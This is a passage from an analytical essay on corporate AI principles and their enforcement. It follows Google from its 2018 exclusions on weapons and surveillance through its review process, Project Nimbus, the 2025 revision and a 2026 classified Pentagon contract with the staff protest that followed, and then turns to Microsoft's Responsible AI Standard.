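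The norms behind the surveillance exclusion are hard to identify. Google acknowledged in 2022 that countries often disagree about what counts as surveillance, and that "norms" can mean different things to different people. It worked with the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) and concluded that any acceptable surveillance must at least satisfy the human rights tests of legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Its reviewers then piloted a procedure in which they examined the end use and the user, and chose safeguards, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces. An engineer could do far more with this guidance than with the original phrase, but the procedure was still a pilot four years after Google had announced the exclusion.

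The international-law exclusion has the best outside standard to check against, since treaties and court judgments exist independently of Google. But it covers only technologies whose purpose violates that law, and hardly anyone builds a technology in order to violate human rights. If a police force bought a face-matching system to find missing children and then used it to follow dissidents, Google could say that the system's purpose had always been lawful.

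### Three requests an engineer might receive

Suppose that in 2019 Google asks one of its engineers to work on a model that steers missiles towards soldiers. The model's principal purpose is injury on any reading, so she can refuse and quote the weapons exclusion to her manager. Her case is less clear if the missile is an interceptor that destroys incoming rockets. She can still refuse if the exclusion covers all weapons, but if it covers only weapons meant to injure people, her manager can reply that an interceptor is meant to prevent injury.

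Next, she is asked to help sell storage, email and computing power to an army. Pichai said that work with the military would continue, and the principles distinguish general-purpose tools from custom ones, so she has no good objection under the exclusions. But if the army later uses the servers to train a model that selects targets, the principles don't make clear whether Google has "deployed" that model or only the army has. The engineers who maintain the servers may never learn that the model exists, and none of the exclusions requires anyone to check what the servers are used for.

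The hardest request is for a model that detects people and vehicles in drone video, which is close to what Maven involved. The same model could help rescuers to find flood survivors or help an air crew to find men with rifles. The four factors don't settle the matter:

- **Purpose:** the model is easy to adapt to a harmful use, which counts against it.
- **Availability:** anyone can download a similar detector, which counts in its favour.
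- **Scale:** the impact depends on how many hours of video the army analyses, which she may not know.
- **Involvement:** a custom model for one military customer is harder to defend than a standard product.

She could argue that the model does not "directly" facilitate injury, because an analyst, a commander and a pilot all make decisions before anyone fires. A colleague could answer that the pilot would have no target without the model. The exclusion can reasonably be read either way.

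A June 2018 Verge report, reproduced on the site Techyes, described Project Maven as hypothetically permissible under Google's new principles but too close for comfort for the company. If so, Google's managers were more cautious than the wording required, and other managers could have kept the contract under the same principles.

### How Google reviewed its own products

Because the principles left so much open, their effect depended on the people who applied them. Google created a Responsible Innovation team in 2018 with about six full-time employees. By the time of Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, hundreds of employees were involved, and the company had three tiers of review. Product teams had their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The central team and several committees for particular areas, such as health and cloud computing, formed the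 next tier. The most difficult cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives.

According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look at forthcoming research papers and products. They identify the relevant principles, assess the likely benefits and harms, and apply precedents from earlier cases. They then decide whether Google should pursue the application and recommend tests and changes. A council of senior executives makes decisions that might affect several products.

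Google Cloud had one of the stricter arrangements. Four senior executives reviewed early-stage deals for custom AI, and all four had to agree, so any one of them could block a deal, at least until someone escalated it.

These committees rejected some products and projects. In 2018 the executive council backed a proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition to other companies' developers. It later approved a tightly restricted product that recognises celebrities. In 2019 a Google Cloud committee rejected products for assessing creditworthiness because, with the data and technology then available, they could disadvantage people by gender or race. It reaffirmed the decision in 2020. Another Google Cloud committee turned down many custom projects of the same kind, and the division then paused all such work until it could reduce the risks.

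The decision on credit rested on the objective about unfair bias, which is vaguer than any of the exclusions. Google still lost business because a committee with the power to refuse had to decide what that objective meant for a particular product. This is good evidence that vague principles can be useful. Such a committee could count as a forum in Bovens's sense, but its members worked for Google, and the public knows of these decisions mainly because Google chose to describe them.

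In 2021 Google's executive council ruled that research on large language models could continue "cautiously", but that none of these models could launch without a full review. LaMDA, a conversational model, went through eleven reviews. In 2022 most reviewed products could launch if their teams adopted the reviewers' suggestions. The number of reviews more than doubled to over 500 in 2023, and most of them concerned generative AI.

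Google also moved the central team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022, and in 2023 it was increasingly merging AI reviews into company-wide risk management. Reviewers now checked early designs against laws, technical standards and the AI principles in one process. This probably brought more products under review. It may also have encouraged teams to concentrate on the law, because Google does not control the consequences of breaking it.

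### The JEDI bid

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a Pentagon cloud project worth up to $10 billion. It said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI principles, and that parts of the contract were outside its government certifications. The principles do not obviously exclude a general cloud service for a military customer, so in giving the first reason Google again seems to have been more cautious than they required.

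The second reason makes the case hard to interpret. Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google pulls out of the race to land Pentagon's $10B cloud computing* (2018), thought Google had little chance of winning anyway. Google also said it would have bid if the Pentagon had divided the work among several suppliers. Dividing the work could have let Google choose only the parts that fitted its principles, but it would also have improved its chances of winning. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the principles lost Google any business. In 2022, with the exclusions still in force, the Pentagon awarded a $9 billion cloud contract to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together.

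### The outside council that lasted nine days

Google tried once to bring in outside advice. On 26 March 2019 its head of global affairs announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which included a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former diplomat. The council was to meet four times that year to consider difficult cases such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

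One council member declined to serve within a week. Hundreds of employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on gay and transgender people (Bergen, *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, 2019). Google dissolved the council on 4 April, saying that it could not function as intended and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

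The loss was limited because the council's role was to advise, and Google did not announce that it could obtain records or stop a product. Still, a published summary would have let outsiders compare the council's advice with what Google did next.

### Project Nimbus

The most serious dispute over the exclusions concerns Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. A New York Times investigation, republished by Deccan Herald as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, found that Google expected $525 million of its $1.26 billion in revenue, or about 42%, to come from the Ministry of Defense. The services included AI tools that detect objects in images and video.

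Before Google signed the Nimbus contract, its lawyers, policy staff and consultants warned that its services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. The consultancy BSR advised Google not to provide AI to the Israeli military. It also recommended putting Google's AI principles into the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance or to harm people. Google could then have enforced against its customer what it had only promised about its own conduct. Israel did not add the principles to the contract.

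The reports conflict on what Google can do about misuse. According to the New York Times investigation, Israel agreed that Google could suspend customers who violated its terms of service or acceptable use policy. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes much weaker powers. According to an internal report it obtained, Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services and could not restrict which services and information the government moved to its cloud. According to a later report, any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the customer's favour. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender requirements did not allow Google to terminate service. Google may have the right to suspend individual users but not to end the contract.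 Outsiders cannot check this because the amended terms are confidential.

Google says Nimbus is for ordinary government work on its commercial cloud and is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. It also says that the ministries have agreed to its usual policies and that it reviews such contracts for compliance with its AI principles. The largest customer is a defence ministry, but that does not disprove Google's account, since armies also run payrolls and hospitals. The Intercept reports that, according to the documents, classified work falls under a separate contract.

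The Intercept also asked Google how Israeli arms makers' use of Nimbus fitted this account. A spokesperson repeated the account and added that Google would not design or deploy AI "as weapons or weapons systems, or for mass surveillance", according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This commitment is narrower than the 2018 principles, which also ruled out technologies that directly facilitate injury and any surveillance, mass or otherwise, that violates international norms.

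Critics say Google cannot keep such promises if it does not know what its customers are doing. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that the arrangement sounded like "a blank check" for the Israeli military. In 2026 the digital rights group EFF accused Google of "willful blindness", though it accepted that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for all the companies involved. It asked Google to publish an independent human rights assessment of Nimbus, disclose how it enforces its principles in such contracts, and suspend services when there is a credible risk of serious harm.

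Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the "technology" in the weapons exclusion. If it is Google's cloud as a whole, its principal purpose is not injury, and Nimbus complies. If it is one customer's use of an object detector, the principal "implementation" might be finding people to attack. Google's reading is easier to apply, because the company can judge a product once, before selling it. But it would allow almost any use of a general-purpose product, including uses for which Google would refuse to build a custom product. The critics' reading fits the word "implementation" better, but it requires monitoring that Google's own staff doubted the contract would permit.

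In a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, a former employee alleged that in 2024 Google's support staff helped a worker at an Israeli military contractor with Gemini, which sometimes failed to identify drones, soldiers and other objects in aerial footage. The complaint linked the footage to operations in Gaza but offered no specific evidence, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post report. Google replied that staff had given standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use.

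That reply has some support in the principles, which list scale as a factor, but the weapons exclusion has no exemption for small customers. Low spending also doesn't necessarily mean little use. Google's separate video-analysis service charges 15 cents a minute for object tracking after the first 1,000 minutes, so $200 would pay for another 22 hours of footage. The customer may have used a product with different prices. Still, this was close to the work employees had protested in 2018, and it reached Google as an ordinary support request.

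In 2025, Alphabet shareholders proposed an independent audit of how the company determines whether customers' military and surveillance uses contribute to human rights harms. The board recommended voting against it. The Intercept reports that the board's reasons included Google's existing human rights oversight and its AI principles, which by then no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance.

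## Google's 2025 revision and its 2026 Pentagon contract

In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions of its 2018 AI principles with three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". Google no longer lists any use that it will not pursue. In 2018 it wrote about what it "will" do, such as testing its systems and giving people notice. The 2025 version never uses the word "will" and lists activities such as "Promoting privacy and security", so an outsider would find it very hard to show that Google had failed to promote privacy.

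| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where "we believe" benefits substantially exceed risks | Develop and deploy where benefits substantially outweigh risks |
| Weapons | Excluded | No mention |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates international norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them |
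| Factors for judging uses | Purpose, availability, scale, Google's involvement | None |
| People affected by a system | Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | "Feedback mechanisms" |
| Personal data | Opportunity for notice and consent | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Unfair bias | Avoid unjust impacts, particularly those related to race, gender, income and similar characteristics | "Avoid unfair bias" |

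The other deletions could affect more people than those on weapons and surveillance, which critics have focused on. A job applicant rejected by a Google system could once have quoted the company's promise of "relevant explanations, and appeal", though the promise was weak because it offered only "appropriate opportunities" for them. Google now mentions only feedback, and does not specify whose. It added one duty, to respect intellectual property rights.

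Google now speaks of oversight that helps its work "align with user goals, social responsibility" and accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it does not rank these aims. If the user is an army whose goals conflict with human rights, an engineer cannot tell from the principles which should prevail.

Google kept the balancing test but moved it under "Bold innovation" and dropped the words "we believe". In theory this makes the test stricter, because a critic no longer has to show what Google believed, but Google still applies the test itself. Google also dropped the promise to add "appropriate safety constraints" when a project carries a material risk of harm.

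### Google's reasons

Google explained the revision in a blog post without mentioning weapons or surveillance. It said AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for developing it safely. It also described a global competition for AI leadership, and said that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

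The spread of general-purpose AI makes a list of excluded uses hard to enforce, but it does not explain why Google had to drop the weapons exclusion. That exclusion depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", so it already left room for general-purpose products. Common frameworks are a poor substitute for exclusions. The framework Google uses for its annual report, from the American standards agency NIST, helps an organisation manage risks but does not specify which customers or projects to refuse.

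The geopolitical reason is stronger, because a company that thinks democracies need advanced weapons has a good reason to help build them. But it is a weaker justification for dropping the surveillance exclusion, which covered only surveillance that violated international norms.

Parts of the 2018 principles survive in the blog post. Google wrote that it would consider whether work needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on widely available technology, which resembles two of the old factors. It also said its work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, which is firmer than "align with". Neither statement is in the revised principles, so an engineer who wants to rely on one has to quote the blog post.

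### Whether the principles changed

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the blog post. He later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", and that their fundamental requirement had always been for benefits to "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who campaigned against the Pentagon contract and then resigned, quotes the interview in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) and objects that Hassabis himself had removed the prohibitions. The essay is one participant's account of events.

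Hassabis is right about the balancing test, which appeared in both the first objective and the first exclusion of the 2018 principles, but he is wrong about the exclusions on weapons and surveillance, which Google removed in 2025.

Google introduced the exclusions in 2018 with the words "In addition to the above objectives", which makes them separate limits from the balancing test. This counts against one reply Hassabis could make. He could argue that the exclusions only applied the test, because Google thought in 2018 that weapons would do more harm than good, and that new circumstances could change the result without changing the principle. But he also said in the same interview that Google had "updated things recently" because of geopolitical uncertainty, so he may have meant only that the basic approach was the same.

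An engineer who objects to working on missile guidance could have refused in 2019 by quoting the weapons exclusion. She now has to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit to national defence, and her managers decide whether she is right.

### The argument over limits fixed in advance

Hassabis has also argued against fixing limits years ahead. Discussing his attempts to negotiate safeguards for DeepMind with Google, he told his biographer that "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places", and that a governance board probably would not do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". He decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question arose. He was not talking about weapons, but his argument against fixing limits early applies to them too.

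The 2018 exclusions give his argument some support. It was unclear whether they ruled out missile interceptors, which save lives, and four years later Google was still working out what "internationally accepted norms" of surveillance were. A company that follows a badly written rule may refuse useful work and accept harmful work that the rule's drafters didn't foresee.

Turner replies that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. He accepts that a board might fail under pressure, but argues that an executive involved in the decision faces the same pressure with worse incentives, including shares in the company and friendships with colleagues. Turner adds that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused to give DeepMind a semi-independent board.

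Turner goes too far when he denies that a balancing test is a principle, since doctors weigh benefits against harms on principle. His better point is that a company that decides case by case makes each decision when the customer is waiting and the money is on offer, which is when it is most likely to overestimate the benefits.

A company could resolve much of the disagreement by changing its limits only through a slow, public procedure, which Google did not have in 2018. The company could announce a proposed change six months ahead, give reasons and wait for objections. That would let it correct a badly drawn limit but prevent it from dropping a good one during a negotiation.

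### The contract of April 2026

Google signed the contract on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended an existing agreement and gives the Pentagon access to Google's AI for classified work through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which other software sends requests to a model. Neither side has published the terms. The Information, a technology news site, obtained some of them, which Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises:

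- The Pentagon can use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- The contract names two uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and both parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for," either.

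The first term includes an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for whatever the law allows. Procurement law did not require Google to accept this clause. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that suppliers can negotiate restrictions on how the government uses their products.

AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that, according to employees who organised a protest letter, Google had proposed wording to *prevent* both uses, while the Pentagon pressed for "all lawful uses". Google was also negotiating under threat, because the Pentagon had recently labelled its rival Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for insisting on similar limits. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that within days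 of the signing, the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

### Why lawyers call the restriction unenforceable

The word "should" weakens the contract's restrictions. Contracts normally create duties with "shall" or "must", and a party that fails in such a duty is in breach. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that "should not be used for" carries no legal weight. The phrase indicates that such uses would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon would not break the contract by going ahead. "Not intended for" is no stronger, because it describes what the parties had in mind when they signed.

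The condition about oversight weakens the statement further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. A commander's approval of a list of target types in the morning might count as oversight for every strike that day. The condition may also apply to surveillance, in which case the parties have not discouraged domestic mass surveillance that a human supervises. The statement does not cover surveillance of people in other countries, whom the 2018 exclusion protected.

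Google could not rely on technical safeguards either. Bullock told Nolan that if a safeguard in the model stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. Some adjustments would be harmless or useful. Removing a filter that blocks questions about explosives, for example, would help a bomb-disposal team. But the government decides which adjustments to request. Bullock thought OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to offer at least some guarantee on domestic surveillance, though he warned that unpublished parts might undermine it.

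That leaves the law as the only firm limit, and it restricts surveillance only loosely. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. Lawfare, discussing OpenAI's contract, observes that terms of this kind leave interpretation to the Pentagon and make enforcement dependent on authorities that the government controls. The statement therefore does quite badly on the six questions. Its standard is the undefined word "appropriate", the customer judges whether that standard is met, and a breach has no consequences.

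### Weighing uses that Google cannot see

Google's principles still call for benefits that "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". But according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the Pentagon's classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google cannot see the requests to its AI, the answers or the decisions that follow. Turner asks how Google can weigh the benefits and harms of uses it does not know about.

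Google could weigh the contract as a whole, much as a firm that sells lorries to an army does not approve each journey. It could estimate that most requests will concern translation, logistics and paperwork, allow for a small chance of serious misuse, and decide that the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but Google has to make its estimate before signing and may never learn whether it was right. If it expected one request in 1,000 to concern the choice of targets and the real figure was one in 20, the balance could be quite different, and nobody at Google would know to reconsider.

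Google also cannot claim that the worst uses were unforeseeable, because the contract names two of them. Google's principles list "monitoring" among the safeguards required for responsible development, but the customer would have to do the monitoring on a network that Google cannot see.

The 2018 exclusions might not have prevented this contract. Injury is not the principal purpose of Gemini, a general-purpose model, and Google sold cloud services to the Pentagon and the Israeli government while the exclusions were in force. Opponents could still have argued that adjusting safety filters for one military customer goes beyond selling a standard product, and that the contract allows "implementation" in weapons, but Google removed the exclusions in February 2025.

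### The drone contest Google left

There is good evidence that Google's internal reviews still stop some military work. On 11 February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest, in which it had already advanced, to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. A commander would say a word such as "left", and the software would turn it into instructions for the drones. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but The Next Web reports that records seen by Bloomberg show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Even Turner accepts that this review had real power.

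Google had dropped its weapons exclusion a year earlier, so the reviewers must have reached their view without relying on it. As with the 2019 decision not to sell products for assessing creditworthiness, people with some influence over a project decided what a vague principle meant in practice. But the public learned of it only from a leak, and an engineer who objects to a similar project cannot easily cite a decision that her employer attributed to resourcing.

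Google refused to build a controller for military drones but agreed to supply the armed forces with a general model for any lawful purpose. Both decisions fit the distinction in its 2025 blog post between bespoke work and widely available technology. The distinction is defensible, because a company that builds a drone controller knows what the controller is for. But it also has the awkward result that Google is most careful about the uses it knows most about, and that a customer can avoid an ethics review by not explaining its plans.

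Technical limits currently restrict what a general model can do in a weapon. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run on a drone. He was more worried that such contracts would set the terms for later systems that don't have those limits.

### Google's defence and its system of review

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that providing API access to commercial models, with "industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security. The company also said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies doing such work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It said it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for either purpose named in the contract without appropriate human oversight. Miller's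 *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in an internal memo that the company had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days.

The appeal to industry standards is weak, because the standard is largely a set of terms that the Pentagon demanded from every supplier. A better defence is that an elected government, answerable to courts and voters, should decide how its armed forces act, and that a company has no mandate to overrule it. The Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The defence based on democratic authority depends on laws adequate to the technology, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warns that without new laws such contracts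 could remain open to loopholes.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before the contract, describes a substantial system of review. Experts review each AI launch under the AI principles, and a forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. A specialist team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which it attacked Google's systems to find weaknesses. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on long-term risks.

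Most of this work happens before release, on a model with its normal safety filters. If Google later relaxes those filters at the Pentagon's request, the military may use a system that behaves differently from the one reviewers approved. Google also describes monitoring "our consumer products" for misuse after launch, but these do not include a model on a classified network.

In October 2026, Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policy and its AI principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report (王, 2026). The check is easier to pass than it was in 2018, because the principles no longer exclude any use.

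In the progress report, Google writes that responsibility "is not only about stopping bad outcomes" but also about giving people access to useful tools. A manager who wants to release a product and an engineer who wants to delay it can therefore both say they are acting responsibly, and the manager usually has more authority.

### The staff letter

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. They wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). They had no power to carry out the duty they claimed, because none of them could stop the contract or inspect what the Pentagon did under it.

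Their argument was mainly about secrecy. An organiser told AFP that classified work is opaque by definition, and the letter concluded that refusing all of it was the only way to "guarantee" that Google would not become associated with serious harm. That conclusion follows if Google needs a guarantee. But refusing all classified work would also rule out projects that few people would object to, such as protecting military networks from intrusion.

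The letter had much less effect than the 2018 petition against Project Maven, which thousands signed. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many of its internal mailing lists, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining power. Protest still had some effect on the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google. They feared it might withdraw again, because it had abandoned Maven and several of its researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

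### Turner's proposed review body

Turner wrote a 25-page framework to give Google an alternative to both refusal and "any lawful use". Under its two standards, Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and it would not turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already specific subjects of investigation. The framework permitted missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda showing why the intended uses were lawful, and would decline uses that did not meet its standards.

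A Defense AI Review Body of seven senior employees would advise on contracts. Google's chief scientist would appoint them, and the cloud division, which sells to governments, would hold two of the seats. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days but could not block it. If executives overruled the body, the decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI employees. Executives could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved findings that the company had broken its standards.

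These rules answer the six questions much better than any version of Google's principles. They name a judge, set a consequence for ignoring it and make the arrangement hard to abolish quietly. Their main weakness is that they depend entirely on the chief scientist. At a lunch in March, Turner suggested that Jeff Dean, then chief scientist, lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Dean left Google in August to start a company, so the body might have lost its sponsor within months of its creation.

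By his own account, Turner sent the framework to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him an answer would take months. Google signed the contract before he received one. Turner acknowledges that the delay may have had a legitimate reason, and that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. Google would therefore probably have lost the contract if it had adopted the framework.

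### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

Google DeepMind's leaders had made an earlier and firmer promise. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, along with thousands of others, promising to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

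Unlike a company's principles, the pledge binds people by name, and Google cannot rewrite it because an outside organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published it. But nobody is responsible for judging whether signatories have kept it, and it does not define "support", so an executive could say that supplying a general-purpose model to an army does not support any particular weapon. Turner replies that Google gave up the power to find out whether it does, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He thinks signatories should explain how staying at Google is consistent with the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold it, or leave.

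His reply is persuasive about the duty to explain. If someone publicly promised not to support autonomous weapons and their company then accepted terms that don't prohibit them, they owe the public an explanation of how the promise and the terms are compatible. It is less clear that every signatory had to resign. The contract permits autonomous weapons without requiring Google to build any, and an executive who stayed might prevent a project like the drone controller.

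### Resignations and the right to refuse

Several employees left. Turner's last day was 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, called his departure "unavoidable" after the contract, according to TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass*. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in October and told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses and seemed to know little about them.

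Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined to work on routing electricity more efficiently, left the same month. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's work with both the American and the Israeli armed forces. She had earlier told Bloomberg that Google encouraged employees with concerns to trust the leadership, but that "it's all left very broad" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). By October, according to 王, she had lost confidence that Google was following its stated values.

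These departures show that some well-informed employees thought the contract was inconsistent with Google's promises, but they give little indication of how many colleagues agreed. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation if they spoke, while Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

Other employees stayed and asked for enforceable rights. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind in Britain voted by 98% to seek union recognition, which would cover about 1,000 staff. They asked Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google replied that the process was at an early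 stage and that its staff as a whole had not voted.

A right to refuse would protect an engineer better than a restored pledge if it were written into her employment contract, because Google could not remove it by editing a web page. The right would work well for a project like the drone controller, which has its own team and an obvious purpose. It would help much less with Gemini, because Google supplies the same model to schools, hospitals and the Pentagon. An engineer who improves Gemini's ability to analyse images cannot withhold that work from military use alone. She would have to stop working on Gemini altogether, which is what the union's proposed "research strikes" would involve.

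## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft has six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. On its website, Microsoft describes each in about a sentence. The one for transparency is "AI systems should be understandable", followed by a question about how to achieve this. These principles are no more specific than Google's or IBM's, but Microsoft has also published the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules its engineers follow to apply them.

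Microsoft introduced the first version of the standard internally in 2019. A group of researchers, engineers and policy experts then spent a year on the second, which the company released publicly in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). Version 2 appears to be the latest version whose full text is public.

### From principle to tool

In version 2, Microsoft breaks each principle into goals and most goals into requirements, then recommends tools for meeting some of the requirements. One of the three fairness goals, F2, is that systems which allocate resources or opportunities should minimise differences in outcomes between demographic groups. The fifth of its nine requirements is to evaluate the system against release criteria that the team has already written down. One recommended tool for this is Fairlearn, a software toolkit for measuring and reducing such differences. Teams must meet the requirements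 but can decide whether a tool suits their system.

| Principle | Goals | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fitness for purpose; A4 data governance; A5 human oversight and control | 26 |
| Transparency | T1 intelligibility for decision-making; T2 communication to stakeholders; T3 disclosure of AI interaction | 14 |
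| Fairness | F1 quality of service; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities; F3 less stereotyping, demeaning and erasing output | 25 |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remedies; RS3 monitoring, feedback and evaluation | 22 |
| Privacy and security | PS1 compliance with the Privacy Standard; PS2 compliance with the Security Policy | None of its own |
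| Inclusiveness | I1 compliance with the Accessibility Standards | None of its own |

The 17 goals contain 87 numbered requirements. Nine goals apply to every AI system, and whether the rest apply depends on what the system does. For privacy, security and inclusiveness, Microsoft refers teams to other company rules, so readers have to find a different document to learn what the privacy principle requires of an engineer.

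Most of the requirements involve writing something down, such as a plan, a test result or a list of people affected. As with the shipping rule, checking that the document exists is easier than judging whether it is any good.

### A hiring tool, from proposal to release

Suppose a Microsoft team wants to build a tool that ranks job applicants and sell it to employers. Almost every requirement in the Responsible AI Standard is addressed to the team as a whole, and only a few assign a role to anyone else.

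The team must first complete an impact assessment early in development, typically when it is defining the product, using a template from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI (A1.1). Reviewers from the compliance process of the team's division must approve the assessment before development begins (A1.2). This is better than requiring an assessment only before release, because a team that has not yet built anything loses little by changing its plans. The team must also revisit the assessment every year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage (A1.3).

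In a table in Microsoft's template, the team lists everyone with a stake in the tool and the potential benefits and harms for each. The team must identify both the recruiters who will use the rankings to make decisions and the applicants those decisions are about (T1.1). It must also test whether both groups can interpret the tool's responses "reasonably well" (T1.3). But no requirement entitles a rejected applicant to reasons or an appeal, and the goal on disclosing AI (T3) covers only systems that imitate human interaction or produce realistic media.

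Next, the team works out whether the tool needs extra review. It checks a list of "Restricted Uses" (A2.1) and answers questions on the template to find out whether the tool is a "Sensitive Use" (A2.2). The team must report sensitive uses to the Office of Responsible AI, which can then impose additional requirements. Microsoft left both definitions out of the published Standard, but the criteria for sensitive uses in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) include a "consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities", which a hiring tool very probably has. The weakness of this step is that the team answers the questions itself, and a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its product as a harmless sorting aid.

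Microsoft goes further on fairness than the other companies because it specifies what to measure. For systems that "directly affect" opportunities in employment, finance, housing and several other fields, the team must set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the opportunity (F2.4). For a hiring tool, that rate is the selection rate, which was 45% for group A and 24% for group B in the earlier example. Before setting the limit, the team must identify the groups at risk, including groups defined by several factors, such as older women (F2.1). It must also collect more data where its datasets leave those groups out (F2.2).

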